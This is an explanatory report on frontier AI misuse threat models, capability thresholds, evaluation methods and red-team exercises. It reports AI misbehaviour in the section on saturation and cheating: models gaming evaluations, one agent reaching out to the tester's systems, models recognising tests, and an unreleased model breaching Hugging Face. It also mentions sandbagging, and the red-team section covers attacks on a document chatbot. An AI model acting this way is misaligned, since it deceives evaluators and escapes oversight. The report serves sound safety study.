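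The other terms in the estimate also differ between novices and skilled groups, so a single average for "malicious users" would hide the danger from each. Far more people have a science degree than have millions of dollars and a trained team, so even a slight improvement in each novice's chances could matter. Skilled groups are rarer, but they are more likely to succeed and could do more harm.

Many frameworks also separate known weapons from novel ones. Governments have had time to prepare for known weapons, and doctors and security services have some idea what to look for. Against a new biological threat, OpenAI expects "few available societal safeguards". For known weapons, the worry is that a model makes existing knowledge usable by people who could not have used it before, while for novel ones the model has to help discover something.

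Threat models often associate more skilled actors with more novel weapons, but not always. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes a Meta framework with three outcomes. In the first, low- and moderately skilled people obtain known weapons of medium impact. In the second, highly skilled groups obtain weapons as powerful as the worst known ones, and in the third, they develop weapons with new capabilities. The second outcome therefore involves high skill but not new capabilities. According to the same comparison, Microsoft grades models from low to critical and treats meaningful help for a moderately skilled person with a known threat as equivalent to meaningful help for an expert with a novel one.

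### How a scenario becomes a threshold

A developer cannot legally act out a misuse scenario to test it, so it restates the scenario as a capability the model would need and tests the model for that. For example, "a science graduate gives up for lack of practical guidance" becomes "the model can give a science graduate enough guidance to finish". Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted by METR, is to identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then define each threshold as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contained capability thresholds of this general kind.

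OpenAI sets a threshold only for dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the AI capability to the harm, and the capability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A group of the company's leaders reviews and approves the resulting threat models.

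The table below compares thresholds from three developers. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. OpenAI's date from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's are worded as METR recorded them in December 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Towards what | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, then using, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
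| Anthropic: novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Creating and using new chemical or biological weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more | Takes the place of a scarce, world-leading specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI: High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
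| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat or, working alone with equipment, producing a regulated or new biological one | Enables the expert, or does the work | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind: uplift level 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Carrying out the company's reference scenarios for CBRN threats | Enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

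Anthropic and OpenAI describe a similar novice but different tasks. Anthropic's novice has to make or obtain a weapon and use it, while OpenAI's only has to create one, so a model that helped only with creation could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's wording is closest to the risk estimate because it refers to expected harm. That makes it harder to test, since expected harm depends partly on how many people will try to misuse the model, and examining the model can't show that.

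The weakest part of these thresholds is their wording for how much a model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the High threshold could refer to helping 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them, a 10,000-fold difference in the middle term of the estimate. Anthropic's "significantly" is similarly vague. The company's threshold for novel weapons is more concrete, because footnotes in the policy describe a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and say that the specialists it would otherwise need number perhaps in the hundreds.

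The fixed baselines in the last column, 2021 or 2023, matter because they capture danger that builds up over successive models. If a developer compared each new model with last year's, or with a competitor's, it might find only a small increase in danger every time, and so might all its competitors, while the total kept growing. Anthropic allows arguments that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, but commits to acknowledging when the absolute risk is significant. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report.

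The thresholds also have different consequences. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model outside the company. At Critical, it is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans protections for novel weapons that are at least as strong as those for known ones and cover more uses of the model. It recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard, with safeguards that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to get past reliably, but says it cannot commit to following its recommendations on its own.

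Developers revise these thresholds as their threat models change. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) rewrote its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A version from 2025 had described help for moderately resourced state programmes and also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI's wording may change soon too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August that it was rewriting its framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the company's first model to reach a Critical threshold, for hacking rather than weapons.

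### What governments know and what they ask for

A company can hire biologists and chemists, but this does not give it access to classified information. The problem is most obvious with nuclear weapons, where an engineer without clearance cannot write a test question about a secret and might not recognise a dangerous answer. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological misuse in a separate research category without a full threshold, and plans to consult the US government on safeguards because classified information is difficult to handle.

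The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had developed a classifier, a program that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency contributed a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's engineers, and Anthropic tested the classifier on invented conversations so that it did not have to hand over its users' real ones. Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in early tests.

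Governments may also know more about who is attempting attacks. Intelligence agencies and police forces see failed plots that the press never reports. These plots are evidence about the number of attempts, the term that companies are worst placed to estimate. In the fraud study, law enforcement officers supplied similar knowledge about ordinary criminals.

NIST has drafted guidance on the whole process, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, usually known as AI 800-1. "Dual-use" means that the same ability can be used for good or harm. NIST asks developers to begin before training by listing the kinds of people who might misuse the planned model and what they would want from it. Developers then estimate the model's likely abilities from those of existing models, so that they can plan safeguards before a dangerous model exists. NIST published the first version in July 2024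 and the second in January 2025. The second put more emphasis on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do, which corresponds to the subtraction in the estimate. It also added advice on chemical and biological misuse.

The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding for companies that sign it. CSET (2025) explains that developers of the most advanced models must always consider CBRN threats, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and must also look for other large-scale risks. They write scenarios of how each risk could occur. They then model how a scenario might unfold after deployment, design their tests partly around the results, and estimate how probable and how severe each risk is. Finally, they compare the estimates with risk tiers set in advance. The Code, as METR quotes it, requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the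 model has not yet reached.

Setting the tiers beforehand stops a company from raising its risk tolerance just before launch, but each company still chooses its own tolerance. CSET also notes that signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only under limited conditions, so outsiders may never learn how a company decided what risk to accept.

### Missing scenarios and missing numbers

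A threat model covers only the dangers that somebody has written down, and requiring those dangers to be measurable narrows the list further. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a category for persuasion, with a threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that ran against their own interest. The 2025 version dropped it because, OpenAI said, persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this reasoning unconvincing, accepting that society would have to supply part of the answer but not that this excused the company. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in a separate document on its legal obligations, which covers harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the EU requires companies to address (OpenAI, 2026).

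Threat modelling usually starts by choosing a human actor, which can leave out threats from the model itself. The rewriting that Axios reported came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A threat model that listed only criminals, terrorists and states would not have covered that breach. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could carry out sabotage themselves, whether or not anyone intended it.

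Secrecy makes the scenarios that companies do write hard to check. There is good reason for it, because a detailed account of where attackers get stuck and what would help them is useful to attackers. Mai and colleagues withheld their detailed mapping of AI abilities to the stages of fraud, and a mapping for biological weapons would be far more sensitive. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in its public risk reports and to try to give a brief reason. It also promises outside review of heavily redacted reports, but this is triggered automatically only by a model's ability to speed up AI research, not by its ability to help with weapons. The trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review in other cases. Without one, readers may have to accept the most important part of a weapons scenario without being able to check it.

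Estimates are poor even where secrecy is not the obstacle. Cybercrime has millions of victims and an industry devoted to counting it, yet GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* surveyed 27 estimates and found totals ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Some of the highest may reflect the commercial interests of security vendors. When analysts disagree this much about a common crime, there is little reason to expect precise estimates for an attack that has rarely or never occurred.

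Experts also disagree about how a disaster would unfold. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* rates biological, chemical and hacking misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that stay on the developer's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first, somebody would notice, and the developer could withdraw the model. OpenAI's fifth test, that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, reflects the opposite fear, that there may be no chance to respond in time or undo the damage. The two views differ on whether the first successful misuse would be small enough to serve as a warning. Past fraud offers many small warnings, but it is a poor guide to a weapon that could cause a pandemic, because a single successful use might be enough to start one.

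Even a rough threat model can help a developer decide what to test. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers work with specialists to find "bottlenecks", the points where a lack of some ability now prevents severe harm, and then test whether a model supplies that ability. Two specialists who disagree a hundredfold about the number of attempts may still agree that a lack of practical laboratory skill stops most novices. Both would then want to test whether the model supplies that skill, which a general biology quiz would not show. The estimate only has to be accurate enough to rank the scenarios sensibly, which requires much less precision than predicting casualties.

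This defence fails if the specialists have picked the wrong bottleneck, because a model could then fail the test and still be dangerous. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance, in much detail, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more expensive alternative, in which novices work through a safe simulation of a large part of a scenario, some with the model and some without. Such a trial does not require guessing which stage is hardest, but someone must still think of the scenario.

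## How capabilities are tested against thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons depends on whether a model could "significantly help" someone with a science degree. Nobody can measure this directly, so developers choose tasks that stand in for parts of the scenario, test how well the model does them, and use the results to argue whether it has reached the threshold. The cheapest tasks are exam questions that a computer can mark, while the most expensive require people to spend weeks in a laboratory.

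Most models never need the expensive tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that begins by comparing a new model with one that developers have already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on science questions, developers can usually stop there. Otherwise they test whether it removes particular bottlenecks, and if no bottleneck seems to be left, they simulate a large part of the scenario with human participants. In practice, developers often run these tests side by side or out of order. The comparison can mislead them if the new model has gained a new kind of ability. For example, a model that could follow live video of a laboratory bench might need a full assessment even if its exam scores were unremarkable.

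### From exam questions to trials with people

A question set works like the household-goods shop's 400 questions, but the questions are much harder and experts answer them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its chemistry and biology questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. By December 2025 the best models scored far above the experts in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry.

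Developers can run a question set quickly and repeat it on each new version of a model. Question sets are most useful for ruling danger out, since a model that fails basic questions is unlikely to guide a novice through anything harder. A high score is more difficult to interpret, because giving good support in a laboratory takes more than knowledge. Scores can also change with the wording of a question, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends asking the same question in several ways. It also suggests keeping some questions secret, because published ones can end up in the training data of later models, which may then reproduce memorised answers.

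In an expert-graded task, the model writes a plan or diagnoses a problem, and specialists mark its work. This is closer to the help a real user would want, but the specialists are scarce and may disagree. Developers usually combine several kinds of test. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with knowledge questions, long written tasks, red-teaming by experts and trials of people with and without the model.

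In a long agent task, testers give the model tools, such as a web browser and a place to run code, and leave it to work for hours. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks to test whether the model could speed up AI research, which has its own threshold. Agent tasks suit computing because the whole job takes place on a computer and a program can often check the result. They are less informative about weapons, because somebody has to make those by hand.

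Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give one group the model, and compare how well the groups do.

| Kind of test | What it costs | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Little, once experts have written the questions | What the model knows, compared with experts and earlier models | Whether anyone could put the knowledge to use |
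| Expert-graded task | Specialists' time to set and mark the work | Whether the model's plans and advice satisfy a specialist | Whether a novice could follow the advice or notice a mistake in it |
| Long agent task | Computing power and a secure place to run the agent | Whether the model can finish hours of work unaided | Physical work |
| Controlled trial | Weeks or months, paid participants and often a laboratory | How much better people do with the model | Newer models and anything outside the simulation |

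### Getting a model's best performance

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, and it begins with removing whatever would make the model refuse. In a hacking exercise in 2026, the AI Security Institute switched off the developers' filters and gave the agents access to the open internet, because a capable attacker would have it. Developers can also test a version of the model with less safety training. Without such steps, a test of dangerous knowledge may measure only the model's tendency to refuse. Red-teamers separately investigate whether the filters would stop a real attacker.

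Testers also try different instructions, include worked examples and ask the model to reason step by step. The Frontier Model Forum advises treating every model in a comparison the same way, since otherwise a difference in scores may reflect only a difference in the testers' effort. It also advises checking for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could.

The number of attempts matters as well. The main result that AISI reports from its tests before release is the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts, as AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains. If a model has the same chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, then:

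chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance of success per attempt)^(number of attempts)

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 65 per cent figure is a fair measure of danger when a failed attempt does little harm to the user and success is obvious, as is often the case for a hacker trying to get into a computer. It exaggerates the danger when a model gives a novice ten different answers to a laboratory problem and the novice cannot tell which one is right.

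### How the computing budget changes the result

Agents use computing power as they work, and testers usually measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A cap on tokens keeps tests affordable and makes models easier to compare. Until recently, according to the AI Security Institute, raising the cap rarely changed the results, because models soon lost track of the task or could not recover from a mistake.

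This is no longer true of hacking and software tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) tested advanced models with a wide range of token budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. About 8 per cent of AISI's narrower hacking tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more, and some needed as many as 50 million.

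The change is clearest in a model's "time horizon", which measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. A model with an 80 per cent time horizon of two hours has an 80 per cent chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. On the narrower hacking tasks, the most advanced models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. A developer that set its threshold at a full working day would therefore find the same models below the threshold with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

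Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent that has run out of tokens looks the same in the results as one that lacks the ability. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

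Testing with a low token cap also understates how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of a large token budget. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a developer tested only at the lower figure, its models could reach a threshold sooner than it had planned for.

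The larger tests are fairly inexpensive. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of AISI's earlier work on hacking, reports an average cost of about $10 for a run at 50 million tokens and a maximum of $60. A full evaluation needs many runs, but one run costs less than an hour of most specialists' time. A criminal could also afford one, so testers have good reason to pay for runs of this size.

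These figures should not be applied to biology. Extra computing power seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Someone growing cells may wait days to learn whether a step worked, and giving a model more tokens does not shorten that wait.

AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to establish the smallest one that gives a meaningful result. If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, the testers have found only a lower bound on its ability, which is a weak basis for concluding that the model is below a threshold.

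### The trial with 153 novices

Most of the first studies of uplift in biology involved only desk work. In the 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI, for example, participants wrote plans or looked for information, using models that are now long out of date. The few hands-on studies had ten participants at most or lasted only a short time.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks chosen to represent skills with both legitimate and harmful uses. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

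The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety filters. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

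The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect from the models. Hong and colleagues had assumed beforehand that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with access to models would finish, but only nine participants did in total. They calculate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or raising it more than two and a half times. In the risk estimate that multiplies attempts, chance of success and harm, the models' effect on the chance of success could therefore still be negative, zero or worryingly large.

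The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in one of the core tasks, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, but this fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent) and statistically significant, although excluding people who attended less makes the two groups less comparable. People with models also completed that task about six days sooner.

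Many participants got partway through a task without finishing it, so the researchers also counted intermediate steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger proportion of the group with models reached that point. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that language models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

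The benefit may have been small partly because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Participants with access to the models sent them an average of 23 requests a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also made mistakes that a novice could not easily recognise. Over the eight weeks, the group with access came to think the models less helpful, while the other group grew more convinced that they were missing out.

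Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between these results and the models' high exam scores. Experts write the exam questions in technical language, so the scores may overstate how much a model can help a novice. Alternatively, the participants may have lacked skill in using language models, in which case the benefit would grow as people became more used to them. People who used the models more did no better at the task with the largest gap, but this does not settle the matter, because frequent users may not have been skilled users.

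The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. It was also harder, because they could work only during sessions and could not ask anybody for help. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

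The trial's main limit is the age of its models. It began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that advanced models could do. The trial is a good baseline for measuring later models, but it is not evidence that a model released in late 2026 is safe.

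### Judging Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic applied stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, without waiting for a trial of this size, because its tests could not rule out that the model would help a novice towards a weapon. The later trial is consistent with that decision, because it couldn't rule out substantial help either. A developer that waited for a trial large enough to prove the danger would probably release several more models before the trial finished.

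Anthropic now calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Treating the model this way lets Anthropic apply the safeguards for known weapons without proving that it has crossed the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic based its CB-2 judgment largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to stand in for scarce experts.

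The higher threshold, CB-2, had already become difficult to judge. In June, Anthropic described its decision that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. CB-2 requires more than that, since the model has to take the place of a world-leading specialist, but how much more is a matter of opinion.

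Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable, with looser safeguards for approved organisations in biology and computer security. The company again decided that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked with the model on difficult scientific problems and specialists graded their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing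 literature and doing calculations, but it overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold but criticises how Anthropic decides. The scores rise with each model, and the company judges whether they have risen too far without first saying which score would be too high. The estimate of working days saved had nearly doubled in under two months, and outsiders could not tell whether an estimate of 30 days would have changed the decision.

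Mowshowitz also expects a sudden jump in ability at some point, perhaps because somebody finds a way around the models' usual failings, and doubts that these tests would reveal it in advance. The objection is strong because the case for staying below CB-2 depends mainly on the models' poor judgement, and a team of attackers could supply some of the missing judgement themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges a similar problem when it lists sudden changes in ability as a limitation of its argument about models that act against their developers' wishes.

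According to MCNAIR's external *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, most of Anthropic's case depended on tests that people had to run, in which the model showed poor strategic judgement and gave badly calibrated advice. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Tests with people are probably the right way to assess judgement, but they are slow, and Anthropic cannot easily run them on every version of a model during training.

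### Saturation, cheating and recognising a test

A test can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. It can then no longer show that a model is below a threshold. This had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy by February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's judgement about whether its models could automate AI research therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Those staff knew the models well, but a small survey of employees is a poor replacement for a measurement.

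Harder tests help only if models don't cheat on them. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for cheating had tried it. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. In its hacking tests, agents have to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system, but some searched the internet for the solution or probed the test software to see whether it leaked the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, one of the five models.

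In one case, AISI had set up a test incorrectly, so no agent could solve it. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and it was often missing from the reasoning they wrote as they worked. AISI uses a second model to look for cheating and has people read the transcripts of the tests whose results it publishes. It believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results, though it can't be certain. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

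Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. A small budget, a fault in the test software or a refusal makes it look less capable. Underestimating capability is the more dangerous error in a threshold decision, because the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. Cheating still makes the evidence less reliable, and testers seldom have time to check transcripts for it before a launch. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

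Some models also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and testers can leave more clues than they realise. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent in a closed test environment and trying to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In its August report, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

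More realistic tests would be harder for an agent to recognise as tests, but giving the agent access to the real internet also gives it more ways to cheat and lets it do harm outside the test. Testers who cut off that access make the test safer, but also more artificial and possibly easier to recognise.

### When developers test again

Developers repeat their tests when they have a substantially new model, and increasingly do so before their own staff use it. Anthropic reviewed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before making it available inside the company in February 2026. This was Anthropic's first such review, according to *Section 1*, part of a set of online notes on the model's documentation. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's systems, so it did not replace the longer tests of whether the model could help with weapons. Anthropic's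 August report also describes a review process before internal use.

Some assessments run on a schedule instead. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and they can cover models that the public has never used. The August report disclosed an unreleased model that was more capable than Mythos 5.

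Developers may also have reason to retest a model that has not changed. Computing power gets cheaper, so an attack that costs too much when a model is released may be affordable a year later. Thousands of outside users also find better ways to elicit the model's capabilities. A pre-release result may therefore understate what the same model can do later.

The tests that give the strongest evidence are the hardest to repeat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September, three weeks before the one for Opus 5.5. The laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, and the results came out six months later. Without a new trial for each release, developers compare each new model with the last, but small increases in danger can add up unnoticed. A new trial every year or so could show how much the models had changed, though it would not keep up with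 releases.

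## How a red-team exercise is run

Developers and deployers use red-teaming to find out whether anyone could get past a model's safeguards, and what the rest of the product would then let that person do. Capability tests instead show what the model could do for someone who had already got past those safeguards. Real attackers change their approach when something fails, so red-teamers can't just work through a fixed list of questions. They still need a plan, a budget, someone with the authority to stop the exercise and someone to fix what they find.

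The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), now at version 1.10, sets out a 15-step exercise for companies that develop or provide systems built on language models. The institute also tried the method on a working system, an internal chatbot that answers employees' questions from a store of business documents, and describes the trial in its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025). The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches the store for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer from them.

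### Who commissions it and who takes part

The exercise begins with a proposal from the manager responsible for the system, or from the security or IT department. The proposal covers the purpose, the system, the timetable, the cost and the people needed. Once senior managers approve it, the system's manager finds the money and staff.

The attack planner has the main role and both designs and carries out the attacks. This person needs to know how attackers and defences work, and must be independent of the manager whose system they attack. Data scientists and experts in the system's field join the team. For a medical system, the experts might be doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know health law. The system's manager supplies diagrams and test accounts, and is later responsible for repairs. Risk, IT and security staff help judge how much damage a successful attack would do.

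A company without a suitable attack planner can hire one. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends a contract that protects confidential information, forbids subcontracting and states who is liable if the exercise causes damage. The household-goods shop could manage with three people: the manager, a hired tester and whoever handles customer complaints.

The first exercise should take place before release. The institute advises the red team to start analysing risks while the company is still planning the system, because problems found late are expensive to fix. Further exercises follow at intervals after release, and whenever the model, its instructions or its security measures change. These can be smaller and cover a single component or threat.

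### Planning the attacks

The attack planner studies the whole system and traces where the model's answers go. An answer that only appears on a screen can mislead a reader, but one that another program runs as a command can do damage before anyone reads it. The planner also records which parts the company built, which it bought and which are open-source, because a part's origin limits what the testers can examine.

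In a black-box test, the testers know no more about the system's design than an outsider would. In a white-box test they know the design, and in a grey-box test they know part of it. A company that uses a supplier's model over the internet can usually run only a black-box test of the model, but it can run a white-box test of its own software. The supplier's terms may also limit the number of requests.

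The team then chooses where to test. Testing the live system gives the most realistic results, but it can slow the service for real users. If the system learns from what people type, testing could also make it permanently worse. A separate copy is safer, though its defences may not match those of the live system.

Before starting, the team agrees what will count as a successful attack, how many times to repeat each attempt and what would make it stop the exercise. It warns any departments the exercise could affect, and may ask security staff to silence some alarms. It also needs a plan for a real attack during the exercise, because staff could easily mistake one for part of the test.

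### Seven risk scenarios for one chatbot

A risk scenario describes where a harm could start and what it could lead to, much like an entry in a threat model. The attack planner suggests weak points. Data scientists and IT staff then judge how feasible an attack is, while the system's manager, the field experts and the risk department judge its effect on the business and its users.

For the document chatbot, the Japan AI Safety Institute imagined attackers such as employees who wanted wider access, staff who had a grievance or were about to leave, and managers curious about other departments. It also imagined likely victims, such as new staff who relied on the document store and executives who based decisions on the chatbot's answers. The team came up with seven scenarios.

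| What could go wrong | Overall risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious request makes the chatbot reveal confidential information or behave improperly | High | Test |
| False or biased material in the document store distorts the answers | High | Test |
| Someone overloads the system, so that it slows, stops or runs up large bills | High | Test |
| The chatbot produces discriminatory or false statements | Medium to high | Test |
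| The chatbot shows people documents that they have no right to open | Low to medium | Postpone |
| An administrator uploads a document that users should not see | High | Test |
| Garbled or mistaken input makes the answers unstable | Medium | Test |

The team postponed the fifth scenario, getting around access rights, because the test environment did not manage them. In most companies, staff have different rights to open documents, so this scenario might be one of the first to test there. The sixth scenario involves a careless administrator rather than an attacker.

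In the institute's sample scoring method, each scenario gets one to three points for feasibility and one to three for impact. At a total of five or six, the company should fix its current system. At three or four, it may be able to wait until it next replaces the system, and at two it doesn't need to act. Because the points are added, a trivial fault that anyone could trigger gets the same score as a disaster that only an expert could cause. The institute lets companies use their own method instead, and a company whose scenarios include a possible disaster probably should.

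### From the first attack to the retest

The planner turns the chosen scenarios into specific attacks and drops any that would cause legal, ethical or social problems. The report still lists the serious attacks that were dropped, so that senior managers know about the untested risks.

The testers begin with an automated tool that tries many known attacks on the model alone. Such tools often record a success where there was none, so experts check the results by hand. They adapt the promising attacks to the scenarios and try them on the complete system, where a filter may stop a harmful answer before it reaches anyone. They repeat each attack because it can fail once and work the next time. They also log every attempt so that someone can rerun a successful attack after the repair. At the end, they close their temporary accounts and make sure staff restore any defences relaxed for the exercise.

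After the attacks, the attack planner writes a report on what the team tried, what succeeded, whether the system's operators noticed and what might help. The manager and other departments check it for factual errors. The manager then estimates the effect on the business and proposes improvements in a final report. If the team finds an urgent weakness, it tells the people responsible immediately.

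This arrangement gives the person responsible for the system considerable control over what senior managers read. The attack planner's independence protects the first report but not the second, which matters because red teams inside companies can come under pressure. A company could easily reduce the problem by sending senior managers both reports.

The manager then drafts an improvement plan, which may include new working procedures and software changes. Once senior managers approve it, the red team disbands. The company later checks the repairs by inspecting settings, reading documents or, if necessary, attacking again. For a language model, attacking again only if necessary seems too lenient, because a repair that stops one harmful answer may not stop the same answer to a differently worded request. Microsoft's red team also warns that repairs can introduce new risks.

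### Four ways to staff an exercise

The Japanese guide allows for in-house or hired attackers, with or without automated tools. Companies that have published their experience combine several kinds of tester, and each kind finds different faults.

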